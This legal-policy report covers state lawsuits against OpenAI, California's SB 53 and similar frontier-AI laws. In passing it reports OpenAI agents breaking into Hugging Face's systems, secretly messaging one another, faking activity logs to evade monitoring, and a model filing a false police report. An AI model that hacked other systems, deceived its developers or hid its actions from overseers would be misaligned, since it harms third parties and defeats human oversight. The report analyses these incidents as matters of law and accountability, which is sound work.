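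Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to an opioid maker's marketing and threw out a $465 million judgment. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company's servers violates that company's rights rather than a right shared by the public, or that its new safeguards have already removed the danger. An appeals court would also face the wider question of whether an unsafe experiment can be a public nuisance because of harm it might cause later.

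Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the practices. That could be hard to calculate, because models earn nothing while they are still in testing.

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, apparently the first US state to do so, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, so there is less doubt than in California that the statements were about a product. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

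Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) opens by quoting OpenAI's web page for parents and replying, "Not so." It then attacks other marketing, including OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm or fix a car without disclosing that it makes mistakes.

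EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises Florida's claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children who were considering suicide. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of answers about the news, though the figure covers several companies' chatbots.

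His legal grounds are Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, product liability and public nuisance. The Act is one of the state laws that follow the FTC's approach to deception. A judge may well dismiss "core to our mission" as puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The complaint also cites a LinkedIn post about ChatGPT keeping teenagers safe by default. That claim will be easier to attack because it is more definite and parents would care about it.

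Florida wants civil penalties, which under its Act can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation, and an order to stop the alleged practices. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that the state also wants a court to make OpenAI overhaul how it collects data from children under 13. OpenAI responded that it keeps updating ChatGPT to recognise acute distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real-world help.

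Florida law also gives OpenAI some technical defences. The state's deceptive-practices Act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, and much of the complaint is about injuries and deaths. Uthmeier can answer that he is seeking penalties for misleading Floridians, not compensation for victims. Against the nuisance claim, OpenAI can cite a 2001 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's attempt to have gun makers' business practices declared a public nuisance.

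The most novel issue is whether Altman is personally liable. Uthmeier alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed the company's safety policies. If an appeals court agreed that this makes a chief executive liable for misleading safety claims, other executives would have a strong personal reason to check such claims before publication.

Uthmeier brought no federal claims and disclaimed any that might be read into the complaint, probably to keep the case in Florida's courts. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed him with their own suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these complaints share lawyers and long identical passages but were filed separately. Eight judges could therefore reach different conclusions about very similar allegations.

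### LASST's hacking claim

LASST's complaint, dated 29 September, is the narrowest of the four. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

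Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This partly blocks OpenAI's obvious defence, which is that the agents acted without anyone at the company telling them to. A company can still dispute whether it caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable.

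The law also keeps the hacking statute's requirement that a defendant act "knowingly." LASST has to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or knowingly caused someone or something else to do so, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST could respond that OpenAI knowingly directed its agents to hack and knew they might escape. The question with the widest consequences is whether that knowledge is enough. If it is, developers could be liable for break-ins by their agents regardless of the promises in their safety policies.

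LASST might lose before a judge reaches that question. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, and the most obvious owner here is Hugging Face. Unless LASST can show that some of its own data were involved, it needs another legal basis for suing. The UCL's unlawful prong is a natural choice because a claim under it can be based on a violation of the hacking statute, but LASST would then have to meet the UCL's own standing requirement.

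### Why private plaintiffs must show a loss

Until 2004, almost anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public. Marc Kasky, for example, sued Nike without claiming that it had harmed him personally. But some lawyers demanded settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches, and in November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64 to stop them. Private plaintiffs must now have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

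The rule does not apply to the attorney general, who sues on behalf of the people of California. Bonta can therefore challenge OpenAI's assurances without finding a customer who paid for ChatGPT because of them. Only public prosecutors can collect the UCL's civil penalties. A private plaintiff can ask for an injunction and the return of money the company took.

The required loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court let customers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." because they would not have bought them otherwise. A nonprofit that has bought nothing can instead rely on staff time it has lost. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the same court held that a doctors' association had lost money or property when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself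 doesn't count, because otherwise any group could create standing by suing.

### The nonprofits' attempt to stop frontier development

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. A LASST lawyer and the law firm that worked on LASST's suit are among the plaintiffs' counsel. The plaintiffs rely only on the UCL. They seek no damages, but want an injunction that would freeze development of the most advanced models.

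The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings and adds that "Defendants are not wrong", rather than accusing them, as California does, of being too reassuring. For example, it cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs use these warnings and recent incidents, such as a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, to argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

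The warnings help show that the companies know about the danger, but knowing about a danger is not itself illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. No California statute bans either outright, so the plaintiffs must identify some other law that the companies are breaking or persuade a judge that the work is unfair because its dangers outweigh its benefits.

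The groups suing also have to show a loss of their own. After the *Aetna* case, staff time spent responding to the companies' products might be enough. OpenAI and the other defendants can reply that some of these groups exist to campaign about AI, so they diverted no staff time from other work.

Even if the plaintiffs have standing, they are asking a single trial judge to decide whether some of the world's most valuable companies may continue their main line of research. California judges can decline to issue a UCL injunction when it would involve them in complex economic policy better left to a legislature or regulator. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court used that reasoning to reject a challenge to how a health insurer paid its providers. The developers will probably cite that case, and freezing frontier AI is a much bigger policy decision than the one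 the court declined to make there.

No defendant had filed a response as of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. A decision on standing would probably matter most to other campaigners, because it would show whether a nonprofit can sue an AI developer under the UCL without waiting for the attorney general to act.

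## Which laws make a company follow its own published policy?

An own-policy law makes it illegal for a company to break a policy it wrote and published. A prosecutor has to prove only that the company published the policy and did not follow it. In a deception case, the prosecutor must also show that the broken promise was likely to mislead someone. California has had an own-policy law for online privacy policies since 2004, and in January 2026 it began applying the same idea to AI developers' safety frameworks through SB 53.

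### The privacy law that came first

The California Online Privacy Protection Act (CalOPPA) requires commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy where visitors will notice it. The policy must list the categories of information the company collects and the kinds of third parties that may receive it. Beyond disclosures like these, the company decides what to promise. For example, CalOPPA does not stop a company from selling its visitors' data, as long as it discloses the sales.

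Once a company has posted a policy, it breaks the law if it fails to follow that policy either "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially". A minor breach is therefore illegal only if it is deliberate.

CalOPPA contains no penalties of its own, so prosecutors enforce it through the "unlawful" prong of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In December 2012 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, brought her first suit under the act, against Delta Air Lines. Delta's smartphone app collected personal details such as customers' names and locations, and Harris alleged that users could not reasonably find a privacy policy for it. She had warned the airline a few weeks earlier.

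A trial judge dismissed Harris's case against Delta in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2016. The courts held that the claim was blocked by the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, a federal law that bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. Neither ruling depended on what Delta had done with anyone's data, so the case left open what counts as breaking a posted policy, which would have been useful to know for SB 53.

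### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 requires only "large frontier developers" to write a framework and follow it. The full text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

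SB 53 places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. They must publish a basic report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would face no fine under SB 53 itself.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue threshold in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm that can build an influential and potentially risky model. They have a point, since a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. The legislature set the threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies. The computing-power threshold could also become outdated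 as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A company's promises about privacy, bias or children's safety mostly fall outside this definition.

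### The duty to write a framework and obey it

The central duty is short. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. In it, the company must describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
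2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
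7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The company must describe an approach to each topic, but the statute sets no minimum for how good the approach must be. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could cover the fifth topic by writing that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful, and a violation of that policy would be hard to detect.

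A firm promise in a company's frontier AI framework, however, becomes a legal duty. If the framework includes the sentence "We will not release a model rated High without safeguard X" and the company releases a High model without X, it has failed to comply with its framework, regardless of what customers thought. If the same sentence were on a sales page, we would have to ask what customers understood by it and whether they cared.

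SB 53 may also help in the harder version of that example, where the testers lean towards High but the company's leaders settle on Medium. The framework might specify who decides the rating and what evidence they must consider. Leaders who ignored that procedure would have violated the framework, even if they sincerely believed in their rating. If the framework leaves the rating to their judgement, the attorney general has a much weaker case.

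SB 53 is stricter than CalOPPA in one respect, because it does not require that a company break its policy "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially". On its face, even an accidental, minor departure from the framework is a breach. The business groups asked the legislature to focus enforcement on material failures and give companies at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty. The final text does neither, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

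### How a company can change its framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the statute does not require the justification to be good. A company could drop a safeguard and explain that it had become too expensive.

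The 30 days appear to run from the change, which leaves a gap between the change and its publication. Suppose the company removes the promise about safeguard X on a Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework three weeks later. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general could reply that the company must "comply with" the framework it has published, since the statute imposes the duties to publish and to comply in a single sentence. No court has ruled on the question, but the attorney general's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by changing its framework in an internal memo.

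Even on that reading, a company can publish a weaker framework and release the model the same day. SB 53 guarantees that the public finds out about the change and the company's stated reason for it.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 itself prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

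Ordinary consumer law can be hard to apply because developers address many of their safety statements to governments and researchers. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements avoids this difficulty because it does not mention consumers or commerce. The ban could cover testimony to a legislature, though a company would probably raise a First Amendment defense.

The main defence is that the ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely but carelessly tells reporters that all the required tests are complete might have acted in good faith, but would not have acted reasonably. The exception applies only to statements, so it does not protect a company that breaks its framework in good faith.

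With each new model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report, and the attorney general can check the specific statements in it. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Those full versions could be some of the best evidence in an investigation.

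### What a breach would cost

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If breaking a promise brings a release forward by a day, a developer of that size could gain far more than the maximum fine for one violation.

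The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the statute does not define. Suppose a developer sells a model for 90 days without a filter that its framework requires. The maximum is $1 million if the release is one violation, but $90 million, or nearly 12 hours of Anthropic's revenue, if each day is a separate violation. If each customer counts as a violation, the total could be far higher.

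The attorney general could argue that each day of a breach is a separate violation, because the duty to "implement" and "comply with" a framework continues every day. The company would respond that California's legislators and voters write daily penalties into a law explicitly when they want them. Proposition 65, the state's law on warnings about toxic chemicals, allows up to $2,500 per day for each violation, and SB 53 has no such wording. SB 53's instruction to set the penalty by "the severity of the violation" also suggests that a judge should treat a long breach as a single, more serious violation rather than many separate ones.

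A middle option is to count each distinct failure as one violation. The penalty clause lists four kinds of failure: not publishing or sending a compliant document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with the framework. A company that skipped a required assessment, released the model without the filter, and wrote in its system card that it had followed its framework would have committed at least three violations. This is probably the most natural reading, and it would keep most fines in the single-digit millions.

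An order to take the model off the market until the filter was ready would hurt the company much more than a civil penalty, but the penalty clause does not mention orders. The attorney general could seek one under the UCL by treating the breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice, and SB 53's closing provisions support this because they preserve remedies under existing law. If a private plaintiff tried the same thing, the company could object that the legislature gave enforcement "only" to the attorney general. But "only" appears in the sentence on civil penalties, so it does not clearly rule out a private claim for an injunction.

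### What the legislature took out

SB 53 succeeded a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty for a first offence could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it. The bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have started at roughly $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions and damages.

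Wiener's second bill began closer to the first than the final law suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators made these changes, among others, to meet opponents' concerns:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
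- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They added the good-faith exception for misleading statements.
- They limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They let developers send summaries of the risks of internal use to the state confidentially, instead of publishing them.

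The loss of the audits probably matters more than the smaller fine, because the attorney general can't seek a fine of any size for a breach that never comes to light. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

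Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal duty shared by all developers would make such cuts harder. But SB 53 only requires companies to have a framework and follow it, so a developer under that pressure could still rewrite its framework.

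### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their policies permitted. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition and is much closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it mainly requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

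| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
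| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |

The $3 million penalty for repeat violations improves on California's lower one, but it is still less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. The shorter reporting deadline may be more useful, because the state learns of an incident while the evidence is fresh.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model and adds the independent audits that California dropped. Audits affect whether anyone can prove a breach, because a prosecutor who reads only the published framework and the system card sees only what the company chose to disclose. An auditor with access to test results and internal decisions can compare them with the framework. How much audits help depends on who chooses the auditor, how much access the company gives and whether the findings reach the attorney general. SB 1047 addressed the last point by letting California's attorney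 general request unredacted copies of records that would be published with redactions.

An audit cannot make up for a weak framework. If a company promises only to consider appropriate safeguards, its auditor can do little more than confirm that it considered them.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could eventually make it easier for California to require audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a framework for third-party assessments of AI systems' potential safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. These laws help create a supply of qualified assessors, but SB 53 still does not require audits.

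### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

The first public test of SB 53 involved its requirement that developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury, but the break-in injured no one. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control over a model, which fits what happened, but it also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

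OpenAI's position is weakest on the fourth kind, which requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, the evaluator METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. There is an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

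Snow testified on 10 August, and METR's report came out later that month, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Even with that evidence, the state would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale the statute sets. The Office of Emergency Services has not publicly changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

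The legislators' late decision to require actual harm for some incidents looks like a mistake in hindsight. A state would want to know about an escape that injures nobody, as a warning before a worse one. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

None of this shows whether OpenAI followed its framework. A developer can break its own rules on internal use without causing a reportable incident, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for that breach alone.

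### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

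On 9 September its head of global affairs proposed adding a duty to notify. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposes that a developer give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security its models circumvented without permission during development or evaluation, if the models materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Hugging Face would have been entitled to such notice. But a victim might prefer to keep the matter quiet, so a duty to tell the state as well would do more for enforcement. Lehane endorsed federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents but did not yet define them.

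Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that expensive monitoring rules could form a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, though he also thought the protections might be needed. The worry about newer companies is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, since a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford to monitor its own tests.

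OpenAI requested its amendment ten days before California's legislative session ended. The two laws that Newsom signed in September dealt with assessors and auditors and left SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident unchanged. On 18 September he issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose recitals mention agents that had worked together to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The order directs a state agency to speed up the new oversight laws and could lead to a requirement for an emergency "kill switch", according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). A governor can direct state agencies by executive order but cannot rewrite a statute, so OpenAI's amendment would still need a vote in the legislature.

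Some California legislators seem willing to regulate AI. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports on an October hearing at which legislators questioned AI executives. On 18 November, the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Mandatory standards would go further than a law that makes a company follow its own policy, because the company could not escape them by rewriting that policy.

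### Could federal law override these statutes?

Delta escaped CalOPPA because Congress had overridden, or preempted, state rules on airline services. Congress has not done the same for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* lists exemptions for laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but none for laws on catastrophic risk. It also notes that only Congress has the authority to override state laws.

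The order therefore leaves SB 53 in force, and a lawsuit against the statute would need another legal basis. A challenger could argue that it violates the constitutional rule against states unduly burdening interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

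The First Amendment may be a greater threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because those parts probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 likewise compels it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that a developer's tests and safeguards are facts about its business. If the developer won, its duty to comply with its own policy would also be harder to enforce, because SB 53 would no longer guarantee a published policy to compare with the company's conduct.

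Supporters of preemption argue that 50 different sets of rules would be costly and would mostly hurt smaller companies. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* compared the danger to California's Environmental Quality Act, which made it much harder to build housing in the state, and warned that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while their American rivals struggled with inconsistent standards. Lehane would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, because the federal government can set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. That is a serious argument when it comes to risks such as biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

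The complaint about inconsistent rules has become less convincing since New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. OpenAI now encourages states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". The stronger objection to preemption is that Congress could override SB 53 and similar laws before creating a federal duty to replace them. Developers would then again be free to break their frameworks unless a prosecutor could show deception or some other wrong.

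Both sides could accept a federal law that was at least as strong, but they disagree about what that would mean. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). ARI argues that it would be inadequate because nobody systematically verifies compliance, and quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". A federal copy of SB 53 that barred states from going further would extend the duty nationwide, but it could eliminate Illinois's audits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a first step whose results can inform federal policy, which is a reason not to fix its current terms for the whole country.

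Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then choose to meet that standard instead. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, so California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

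## Do developers promise less once their promises can be enforced?

A company can comply with a law that makes it follow its own safety policy either by keeping its promises or by promising less. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of which companies will do. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic still make detailed safety promises, but many of these are in voluntary documents, and the separate documents they wrote to satisfy the law are mostly vaguer.

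The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, made the first public accusations under SB 53. It accused OpenAI in February 2026, and again in September, of breaking the law. The two accusations concern different OpenAI documents, and the second document is much harder to violate.

### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. For models with that rating, a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not have the required safeguards in place.

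OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

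The table gives OpenAI a little support, because the column describing the risk contains the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The column listing the safeguards has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, treated cybersecurity as the one category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

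If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A violation would also be hard to prove under the Midas Project's reading. The requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, not the public release, and outsiders cannot easily find out how widely OpenAI's staff used the model or what safeguards surrounded it. OpenAI might also argue that the requirement never applied, since it wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

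But OpenAI also wrote there that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The attorney general could therefore ask whether the opening statement was misleading, since SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

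### The September dispute over missing risk tiers

In May OpenAI published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for SB 53 to apply to. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still exploratory.

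The Midas Project found that OpenAI then released three models without publishing a tier for any category (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead rated them under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

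OpenAI promises less in its text than the accusation suggests. The company says it will estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it will publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It does not say that it will publish the tiers, so it could argue that it assigned them internally and had no obligation to disclose them.

The Midas Project would have a stronger case if it relied on SB 53's own requirement to report on catastrophic risks, including loss of control, with each new model. If the system cards really contain nothing on loss of control, OpenAI either did not assess the risk or did not publish the result. OpenAI might respond that its tests for AI self-improvement partly address this risk.

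OpenAI had to argue in February that a fairly firm sentence was ambiguous, but by September its legal document was so loosely worded that it hardly needed that argument.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has not publicly acted on either accusation. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The caption of his November suit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53.

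The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other companies, including Google, which has promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, and later said it had carried out additional ones.

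### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to separate its legal duties from its voluntary promises. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It said this would be its compliance document for the law, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary. OpenAI did much the same in May. It describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says its Frontier Governance Framework addresses specific regulatory obligations.

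OpenAI's two documents differ most clearly at the top of the cyber scale. Both describe, in nearly the same words, a model that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework classifies this model as "Critical" and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework classifies it as "Tier 3", which does not trigger a halt. In that framework, OpenAI does promise not to deploy any model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

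This difference may already have mattered. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. If the April 2025 wording still applied, OpenAI had to specify the required safeguards before developing the model further. A prosecutor limited to the Frontier Governance Framework could not enforce that condition.

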